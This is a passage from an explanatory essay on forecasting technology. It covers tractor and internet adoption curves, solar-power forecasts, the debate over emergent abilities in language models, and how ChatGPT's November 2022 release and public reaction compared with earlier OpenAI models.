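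Officials saw the fall in horse breeding and concluded that work animals would run short. The Department of Agriculture published an article headed "Shortage of Work Animals in Sight", and Time reported that the department was advising farmers to breed more mares. In 1931 the department's yearbook warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year. The department had the right numbers but assumed that demand for horses would hold. That assumption had some basis, since breeding did recover a little during the Depression. The awareness lag came from how officials interpreted the data, and better data would not have shortened it.

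The comparison with AI is imperfect. A farmer with healthy horses had a reason to keep them until they grew old, whereas a company can start or stop using an AI model within days, so a similar replacement could happen faster. The essay on horse employment argues that no economic law protects human jobs, because being relatively better at ploughing than at haulage could not save a horse once it earned less than its keep. But in the discussion below the essay, its author concedes that tractors made feed cheaper but not stables or veterinary care, whereas AI might lower the cost of living much more broadly. Unlike horses, people can also vote, and many own shares in the machines.

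### The adoption curve

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when half of the possible users have adopted the technology, and k sets the speed of adoption. The formula is equivalent to the one for expected scores in chess, with time in place of the rating difference.

The curve is easiest to understand through odds, the number of adopters for each non-adopter. Under this formula the odds grow by the same percentage every year. At 1% adoption they are 1 to 99, and at 10% they are 1 to 9, so they have grown elevenfold. At 50% they are 1 to 1, which takes another ninefold growth. The time for each stretch is the logarithm of that growth divided by k:

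from 1% to 10%: ln 11 / k = 2.40 / k

from 10% to 50%: ln 9 / k = 2.20 / k

Going from 1% to 10% takes almost the same time as going from 10% to 50%, but adds only nine percentage points rather than forty. Someone who starts paying attention at 10% will think the technology came from nowhere, although slightly more than half of the time between 1% and 50% has already passed.

Tractor adoption in the United States is a fair test of the formula. Between 1920 and 1930 the share of farms with a tractor rose from 3.6% to 13.5%, which makes k about 0.14 a year. At that pace, the climb from 1% to 10% takes about seventeen years and the climb from 10% to 50% about sixteen. Extending the curve from 1930 predicts that half of farms would have a tractor by 1943. They reached that share around 1951, because adoption slowed to less than half its earlier pace during the 1930s, when farmers were short of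 money and tractors had become more expensive in real terms. An error of eight years is not bad for a forecast made on the eve of the Depression, but it shows that k stays constant only while the conditions behind it do.

The formula also assumes that everyone adopts in the end. By 1969 only 81% of American farms reported a tractor, and the share was rising slowly. Many small farms hired a neighbour with a machine instead of buying their own. A forecaster has to decide what counts as 100%, and early data are almost useless for that. Far below the halfway point the curve is nearly exponential, so the early numbers look almost the same whether growth will level off soon at a low ceiling or much later at a high one.

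### Counting computers on the internet

The internet shows how badly this can mislead. A host is a computer with its own address on the network. The list in Savetz (1994), in *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994*, runs from 213 hosts in August 1981 to 2,217,000 in January 1994, an average doubling time of eleven months. These are its October counts:

| October | Hosts | Added in the year | Growth in the year |
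|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 159,000 | – | – |
| 1990 | 313,000 | 154,000 | 97% |
| 1991 | 617,000 | 304,000 | 97% |
| 1992 | 1,136,000 | 519,000 | 84% |
| 1993 | 2,056,000 | 920,000 | 81% |

The percentage growth fell slightly while the number of new hosts rose sixfold. Because of this slowdown, an adoption curve fitted to these five counts levels off at around ten million hosts. The actual count passed ten million in 1996 and eventually reached about a billion.

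The host counts also have flaws. The steepest rise in Savetz's list, fourteenfold between October 1985 and December 1987, may partly come from a change in counting. Lottor explains in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)* that practically every early host was registered in one official table. Later counts came from a program that searched the new system of domain names. *Internet Growth*, a page of data from Network Wizards, warns that many of the addresses in such counts may not belong to a working machine.

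Public attention to the internet grew less steadily than the network itself. The Clinton administration published a plan for a national information network in September 1993. Shares in Netscape, which made software for viewing web pages, more than doubled in price on their first day of trading in August 1995. Newsweek named 1995 the year of the internet. In February 1996 the president signed a law against indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck down most of the law the following year. A count of articles or speeches would be better evidence of attention than these landmarks. Still, the number of hosts rose to about 9.5 million by January 1996. It had doubled about every eleven and a half months over the two years in which the internet became front-page news, almost exactly its average pace since 1981.

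People were also responding to a real change in how useful the internet was, which a count of machines does not measure. In 1993 a program called Mosaic let people browse the web by clicking on words and pictures, so the internet became useful to many who would never have typed commands into a terminal. The best explanation for the burst of attention from 1993 to 1996 is that steady growth had made the network large enough to matter just as Mosaic made it easy to use.

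Engineers had acted on the trend earlier. The routers that direct the network's traffic kept tables of destinations, and Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Growth rate projections* records that these tables had doubled in size every ten months between 1988 and 1991. In January 1992 a full table had about 4,700 entries. The engineers assumed that the growth would continue and designed a new system of addresses to handle it. They had an advantage that legislators seldom get, because they could tie a specific number to a specific failure.

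Host counts measure how widely people use a technology, while the ECI and time horizons measure what a technology can do and have no natural maximum. The adoption curve therefore fits the spread of AI products much better than it fits the progress of the models. AI products may still spread at a different pace, because the internet needed new computers and lines, while ChatGPT could reach people through devices they already owned.

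### Solar power and the forecast that growth would stop

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments on energy, underestimated how fast solar power would grow. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels, and the agency's outlook that year projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016.

Solar capacity grew by about 40% a year, doubling every two years, while the outlook had implied growth of about 12% a year, or a doubling every six years. The additions it projected averaged 10.5 gigawatts a year, less than the world installed in 2010 alone.

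The agency made the same mistake repeatedly. A widely shared chart by the Dutch energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compares its successive outlooks with the solar panels actually installed each year. Outlook after outlook starts from the latest figure and predicts that annual installations will stay roughly level, but they kept rising. The agency raised its starting point each time and still forecast almost no growth from there.

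The IEA's analysts understood compound growth, so their underestimates of solar power had a different cause from the errors people make when they guess at exponential curves in experiments. The agency presents its outlooks as scenarios showing the effects of given policies. It can fairly say that many governments later did more for solar power than they had promised, but this explains a single miss better than a long run of misses in the same direction. Each doubling of total production cut the price of panels by roughly a fifth, which brought in new buyers, and the scenarios also gave too little weight to this feedback.

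Solar capacity eventually grew more slowly in percentage terms. It rose from about 300 gigawatts at the end of 2016 to about 1,400 at the end of 2023, or about 25% a year. The agency was right that 40% annual growth could not last, but the world still added far more panels each year at the slower rate than it had at the faster one.

Steep growth does sometimes flatten as expected. On the ARPAnet, the research network that preceded the internet, traffic rose thirtyfold in less than two years up to August 1973, then slowed to about 25% growth a year. *WAN TCP growth trends* describes the slowdown as unsurprising because the network was by then close to capacity. The solar outlooks lacked this kind of evidence, which combines a known limit with a measurement of how near it is.

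Forecasters who expect AI progress to level off can point to possible limits too, such as the supply of chips, electricity or training data. But a slowdown is harder to measure in AI than in solar power, where a gigawatt of panels is the same unit every year. AI benchmark scores may flatten because the benchmark is saturated, even if progress continues.

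## Emergent abilities: jumps that depend on how answers are scored

A benchmark score can get stuck at the bottom of its scale as well as at the top. OpenAI's GPT-3 came in eight sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every version with under 6 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training) added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters scored 8%, and the one with 175 billion scored 80%.

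The models' general ability to predict text improved far more evenly. Developers measure it by the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the words that come next. Loss follows a regular curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared the loss to the average weather of a season and a single skill to the weather on one day. They saw a problem for policy because predictable loss makes it safer to invest in a larger model, but no one can say beforehand exactly what the model will be able to do.

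### Flat lines, then a steep climb

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named such skills in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the scores of the smaller models. The paper charts eight examples from five families of models. In each one, the score stays near random guessing while the computing power used in training grows, often by several powers of ten, and then rises steeply.

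"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" sorts the 210 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. Performance improved smoothly with scale on 58 tasks and was emergent on 67, while no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 were too noisy, too small or too irregular to classify. Two of the paper's researchers sorted the tasks by judgement, because no exact rule defines when a score is near random. There was no clear pattern in the kinds of task that were emergent. Some of the first examples of emergence were in arithmetic, but a relatively low share of BIG-bench's arithmetic tasks were emergent.

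Flat scores were easy to misread as a flaw in a model's design. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but used about eight times as much training compute, beat chance. Wei and colleagues therefore described tasks that no model could yet do as prime candidates for future emergence. Their list of 45 such tasks included program synthesis and a set of Python challenges, and programming later became one of the areas where AI improved most.

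These charts plot scores against scale, not time. OpenAI described all eight sizes of GPT-3 in one paper, so the climb in its addition scores does not correspond to any period of time. Neighbouring points can also be far apart in scale. The second-largest version of DeepMind's Gopher scored roughly at chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, while the largest scored 60%. The largest had used 43 times as much compute, and the chart cannot show how scores changed between the two.

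The same ability can also appear at different scales in different models. A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where two larger models had not, possibly because its training data was better.

### Ten tokens, all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

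loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero

The probability of getting one token right is then

p = e^(−loss)

and it also rises gradually. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a ten-token answer then earns credit with probability p^10, if errors are independent of one another.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Answers with all ten right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
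| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% adds only 11 percentage points to the strict score, while raising it from 80% to 95%, a gain half as large, adds 49. The last column describes the same answers and shows no sudden jump. Similarly, steady gains in chess rating produce sudden changes in results.

Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with p at 50% gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten. A reader who saw that score would conclude that the model cannot do the task at all.

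Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 and its close relatives, using four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing scoring, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens needed changing to make each answer correct, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above zero under the strict rule. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens. The researchers acknowledge that errors are not independent, so the formula is only an approximation.

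"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found possible emergence on BIG-bench under at most 5 of the 39 scoring methods. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from just two methods: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple choice, which gives credit only if the correct option gets the highest probability. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two methods. In a more direct test, the paper took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under multiple choice and rescored them with a continuous measure, the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

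In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly. These experiments prove that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it produced all the published ones.

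Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that language models might still have emergent abilities and that their criticism applies to earlier claims. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further and suggested that people could perhaps put this worry about AI to rest. Quanta Magazine reported the finding but noted that other scientists did not think it fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

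### Jumps that smoother scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and accepted part of it. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew, even while small models scored near chance. But when they rescored three tasks with measures that give partial credit, performance still rose sharply at the same scale. This is weaker evidence against the scoring explanation than it may seem, because partial credit need not be proportional to ability. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one widely used partial-credit measure changed sharply in response to a small change in the error rate.

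In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defended strict scoring because it often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Both accept that strict scores can climb steeply while the loss on the same answers improves gradually. They disagree about which of the two should count as the ability, and the field has not settled the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both views. For anyone who needs advance warning, it matters more whether the gradual measure can be used to predict when the strict scores will climb.

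Multiple-choice tests are the hardest case for the scoring explanation, because the answer is a single choice rather than a string of tokens that must all be correct. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tracked their scores on twelve tests. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, models of every size stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option.

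The Brier score improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues warn that this does not always mean a model has become better at the task. The score adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to one option at random scores 1.5 on average. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although it is no more likely to pick the right answer. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger models give less extreme probabilities. The smooth curve for LaMDA may therefore partly reflect less confident guessing, which would weaken the evidence against a real jump.

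*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that a jump can be real in each model and still belong to a gradual trend. The experiments used toy models and partly retrained language models, because training many large models from scratch costs too much. Some training runs produced a jump as the models grew and others a straight line, even though the runs differed only in their random starting numbers. The chance that a run would learn the skill changed continuously with model size. If large models behave in the same way, a forecaster could estimate the odds that the next one will have a certain skill but not guarantee it.

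### Predicting a skill from smaller models

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 2% to 4%, but also raises that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer has improved, but it now gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too. On one science test, the log of the right answer's probability correlated strongly with computing power for about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% once the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong options. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure, did not restore the predictability, so such a measure can remove the appearance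 of a jump without making the result easier to forecast.

Actual forecasts also had a poor record. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed sudden leaps. In the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, were noisy or had no trend. Small details of the experiments also affected the results. A test of common sense had an irregular pattern in one group's experiments and a clean trend in another's.

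Newer methods do better. Researchers at Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a simple formula to twelve benchmarks:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Here C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are positive numbers that depend on the benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula works in the same way as the p^10 argument, because the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p, which removes the sudden climb. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller models, leaving out any that scored less than five points above chance because those scores were too noisy. They then used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage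 points, and the largest, on school mathematics problems, was under six.

GPT-3's addition scores give a rough idea of how well this formula could have predicted progress in 2020. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% of additions right, and I assume 1% for the 2.7-billion version, the most the published figures allow. A curve through those two points predicts 39% for the largest version, which used about 14 times the compute of the 13-billion one. A lower starting score would give a steeper curve and a higher prediction. The actual score was 80%, so someone with the 13-billion model and the right formula could have expected a large improvement, though not its full extent. This test is generous to the formula, because nobody had validated it in 2020, one of the two points is in the range that Krajewski and colleagues exclude, and the forecast extrapolates twice as far as theirs did.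 Someone who had only the models below 6 billion parameters would have had almost nothing to fit.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for a better signal than the final score. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they used the records of openly available models to train a predictor that combines a model's accuracy so far with its loss on individual tokens. The predictor's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves. But it still relies partly on accuracy, which is least informative while a model is scoring near chance.

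Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, designed their method for that situation. They feed a model a solution written by an expert, which can be a person or a stronger model, and record how well the model predicts each next token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps. These measurements forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. When used to rank 18 models on six hard tests, they achieved a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. This is the best answer so far to Wei's doubt that a smooth measure could predict a strict one, although it requires a set of expert solutions for each kind of task.

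A low loss on ordinary text is a poor guide for comparing models from different developers, partly because developers train on different data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody could have named those abilities in advance. The paper's review of earlier work also finds that better measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity in test scores.

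### What a policymaker could have foreseen

An official who saw only GPT-3's strict scores on three-digit addition would have learned almost nothing from the smaller versions. Counting wrong digits would probably have shown steady improvement, as it did for the sums that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored in 2023. With that count and the p^10 calculation, the official could have roughly estimated how much more reliable each digit had to become before people could trust the answers.

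An official would need both the success rate per step and the success rate on whole tasks, because the per-step rate can make an important change look small. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right, and any mistake ruins the task. It finishes a ten-step task 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only 37% of the time. Raising its per-step rate to 99.9% looks like a small improvement, yet the model would then finish the hundred-step task 90% of the time. Real systems can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so these figures are only a guide to how success depends on task length.

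Forecasts of average performance may also be less useful to governments than estimates of what the best models could do. Developers can improve a model considerably after its main training without using much more compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the upper range of scores models can reach with a given amount of initial training compute. That range is a safer basis for planning when an agency is preparing for a dangerous capability.

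No measure could have helped people foresee a skill that nobody had thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues describe a fantasy game built on GPT-3 whose players found that the right prompts could get it to discuss any subject. The public had some notice of this general problem. The month OpenAI released ChatGPT, Wei and Tay (2022) wrote on Google's research blog, in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, that performance on certain tasks does not improve predictably. A legislator could have concluded from this that surprises were likely, but not which skills to prepare for.

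Even a good forecast of a known skill would have given the official only the computing power a model needed, not a date, because only the developers knew when they planned to train one that large. The developers also held most of the evidence. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues could run their arithmetic tests on OpenAI's models because OpenAI let outsiders query them, but for other companies' models they had to rely on published results.

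## The release of ChatGPT in November 2022

ChatGPT made language models famous, but OpenAI built it on a model that had finished training in early 2022, and programmers had been using closely related models for months. The available abilities had changed only a little in the month when public attention surged. By the launch on 30 November, OpenAI had also trained a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it did not release until the following March.

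### From GPT-3 to a two-week deadline

GPT-3 received plenty of press coverage when OpenAI introduced it in May 2020, but few people could try it. The model stayed on OpenAI's computers, and registered users sent it text through a restricted test site (*What's in a Measurement?*, 2021). It was also awkward to use, because OpenAI had trained it to continue text, not to answer requests. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the original GPT-3 on a range of language tasks. On most of them, it rarely produced a usable answer unless the prompt ended with a cue such as the word "Answer".

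In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. People ranked several answers to the same request, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the language model to write answers that the second model rated highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The next base model finished training at about the same time, in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022). Programmers used it and its variants that year under names such as code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002. OpenAI called the new series GPT-3.5 but, according to AIwire (2022), had not announced it before ChatGPT came out, so even someone who followed the trade press could have missed it.

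Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that a team at OpenAI started on the chatbot early in 2022, originally to improve the underlying models, since conversations give constant feedback. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Kahn that test users did not take to it because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the data to train them.

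In mid-November, an OpenAI executive told staff to release the general chatbot within two weeks. A New York Times report from early 2023, reprinted in Khaleej Times, gives two reasons: some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought feedback on an old model would help them improve GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article that gives a third: excitement over image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thirteen days after the order, OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense.

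### The launch month against the two years before it

The MMLU exam questions are the most useful common measure because OpenAI's models from 2020 to 2023 have been tested on them. Guessing earns 25%. The GPT-3 score below comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the test. The other scores come from *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (2023), for which Fu, Ou and colleagues measured some scores and collected the rest from earlier papers.

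| Model | Who could use it, and when | Exam questions (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Reasoning puzzles (BIG-bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Registered users, 2020 | 43.9% | – | – |
| text-davinci-002 | Developers, 2022 | 60.0% | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | Developers, 2022 | 64.5% | 66.6% | 73.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | Developers, November 2022 | 64.6% | – | 70.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | ChatGPT's model, as sold to developers in 2023 | 67.3% | 74.9% | 70.1% |
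| GPT-4 | Public, March 2023 | 86.4% | 92.0% | – |

The exam score rose by more than 20 percentage points between GPT-3 and code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 series. The two models from November 2022 scored 0.1 and 2.8 points higher than code-davinci-002. Both did slightly worse than it on the reasoning puzzles. On a programming test, ChatGPT's model scored 48.1%, up from 47.0%. School mathematics was the exception, with a gain of eight points.

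Differences of two or three points mean little here, because testing procedures varied. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-3.5 an exam score of 70.0%, 2.7 points above the figure Fu and colleagues measured. Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing the models on 21 sets of language tasks. They found text-davinci-003 about as good as text-davinci-002 on most tasks and worse on two kinds, and judged that RLHF had made the answers more human-like without making the model much more capable.

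Flan-PaLM, which Google had published in October 2022, scored higher than ChatGPT on MMLU (70.9% in Fu's table), but the public could not use it.

The scores can also be compared with the earlier trend, in a rough version of the calculation AI Impacts uses to measure jumps. From May 2020 to early 2022, the exam scores of OpenAI's models rose by about one point a month. At that rate, they would have reached about 74% by the end of November 2022, so ChatGPT, at 67 to 70%, was slightly behind the trend. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, when the trend predicted about 71%. It scored 86%, which put it roughly fifteen months ahead. The trend is based on only two scores, and some of GPT-4's score may reflect work that OpenAI did after August. But if OpenAI's models made a jump in 2022, it probably happened in the summer, when the public could not see it.

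### A surprise to its makers

The people who built ChatGPT did not think of it as a breakthrough. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the team had not wanted to oversell it as "a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said standard benchmarks showed little difference between ChatGPT and the earlier models, though it was easier to use. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year.

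Expectations inside the company were low. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes. Willison (2023) quotes an account in The Atlantic of a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman reported a million users within five days. Schulman had expected a following but not mainstream popularity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the hype. Three months after the launch, Leike told Heaven that the team still did not know what had made ChatGPT spread.

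Some of this modesty may have been tactical. According to the New York Times report, Altman worried that too much hype would provoke a regulatory backlash and asked Brockman to delete a tweet announcing two million users. But the betting pool predates the hype, and the benchmark scores support what Schulman said about them.

OpenAI's staff knew more about the abilities of language models than almost anyone, but the most optimistic guess in the pool was too low by a factor of at least ten. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who spend all their time with the models forget how surprising they can be to outsiders. Some employees had thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. They were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, while most of the public had never used a large language model.

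### How large the reaction was

The commentator Alan D. Thompson (2022) writes in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, while GPT-3 took about two years. He also gives the often repeated figure of 100 million ChatGPT users after two months. The New York Times reported a much lower number for about the same date, just over 30 million, which is probably more accurate because it came from two people who knew OpenAI's figures.

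Use of ChatGPT kept growing. Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025) gives 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, or three doublings in about two years. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products in September 2026.

Press attention had a more uneven history. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews earlier studies and describes a steep rise in coverage of AI that began around 2014 to 2016. One study of four British and American outlets found that coverage declined after 2018. OpenAI's largest language model had 110 million parameters in 2018 and 175 billion in 2020, so coverage in those outlets was falling during some of the technology's fastest growth.

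Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although the researchers describe the increase as tenfold in their abstract. At most of the sites, between half and three-quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. The articles that didn't mention it, perhaps 200 to 400 a month, still exceeded the earlier monthly average, so the launch seems to have drawn attention to AI in general. The researchers may have overestimated the increase because they found the articles through Google, which tends to favour recent pages.

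The tone changed too. Two people independently read 400 sentences about danger, all taken from the collection. About a third of the sentences from before the launch presented AI as the source of the danger, compared with about two-thirds of those from afterwards. Many of the new worries concerned specific uses such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague warnings about the risks of AI roughly doubled as well.

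Most of the press took weeks to react. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 173 headlines about AI or ChatGPT from 23 to 30 November (about 22 a day), 748 in December (24 a day) and 2,716 in February (97 a day). The later rise coincided with news of competition between two of the world's largest companies, which gave editors who had ignored a new chatbot a story to cover. Microsoft announced an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI in January and relaunched its search engine with OpenAI's technology in February. Google declared a "code red" and sped up work on its own AI products.

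Search data are harder to interpret. Ryazanov and colleagues say that public interest in AI, as measured by Google Trends, rose by several orders of magnitude. Google Trends gives relative figures on a scale from 0 to 100, which is too coarse to support that claim, and searches for "ChatGPT" were bound to start from almost nothing. The timing is more informative, because searches surged immediately after the launch, weeks before the big rise in headlines.

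The survey evidence is more about public understanding of AI than awareness of it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) cites a 2023 Pew Research report in which only a small share of Americans could correctly identify AI in everyday situations. In the paper's own survey, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI specialists judged 71 possible developments in AI, and the specialists consistently thought them more likely than the public did. Years of publicity had evidently not closed this gap.

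### Why ChatGPT and not its predecessors

ChatGPT gave the public several features at once, including free access, a chat window, a model that followed instructions, and answers that were easy to share. Comparing it with other releases helps to separate the effects of these features.

The effect of training models to follow instructions is the best measured. In OpenAI's tests for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. People preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's for 70.2% of prompts. Under the formula for chess ratings, 85% and 70.2% correspond to leads of about 300 and 150 points. The two tests used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests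 that learning to follow instructions mattered more to ordinary users than GPT-4's large gain in exam scores.

Inexperienced users gained the most from instruction training. When the researchers put worked examples into GPT-3's prompts, as a skilled user might, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%, and its lead in rating points shrank by roughly half. But instruction training was not enough by itself, since developers had had access to InstructGPT for ten months before ChatGPT came out and the public had hardly noticed.

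OpenAI came close to running an experiment on the effects of access and the chat window when it released text-davinci-003 at about the same time as ChatGPT. The two models came from the same series, had both gone through RLHF and had similar scores. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered them together. Text-davinci-003 was a service for programmers, while ChatGPT was a free web page where anyone could type a question. Few people outside the field have heard of text-davinci-003. Since the models differed so little in ability, most of the difference in their reception must come from how people could reach and use them.

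A public chat window helped only if the model behind it was good enough. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot some months before ChatGPT, and it flopped. In November 2022 the company withdrew another AI system, Galactica, after three days.

ChatGPT introduced the chat window and free access together, so their effects are hard to separate. Schulman gave the chat format some of the credit, because users could get what they wanted by going back and forth. The same chatbot was used without open access only in the private test, and accounts of that test conflict. Brockman recalled testers who did not know what to say to it, while Schulman and Fedus remembered testers responding well. They may have been thinking of different stages of the test, which lasted several months.

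If Brockman's version is right, sharing may have given people what the testers lacked, an idea of what to try. Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers in the days after the launch. Kahn lists uses people found in the first 24 hours, including fixing a piece of code and writing a cookie recipe and a script for the sitcom Seinfeld. The slow growth in headlines also suggests that sharing mattered, since the first million users arrived while the press was paying little more attention than before. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and it explains how the news spread better than why people liked ChatGPT.

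### The case for a real threshold

Something important may have changed even though benchmark scores stayed flat. A new user who gets two or three useless replies is likely to leave. If a model gives a usable reply to 50% of ordinary requests, a user's first three requests will all succeed only one time in eight. At 80%, they will all succeed about half the time. Exam scores would not reflect that improvement if it came from understanding what people wanted, because an exam question already makes clear what kind of answer it requires.

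Some of ChatGPT's training was new in November 2022. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 only on good examples of answers, so text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were the first models to combine the GPT-3.5 base with full RLHF. ChatGPT also learned from conversations written by human trainers, which Fedus told Heaven had a large positive effect. Leike also thought people were responding to real progress in the model's helpfulness, though he did not consider it fundamentally more capable.

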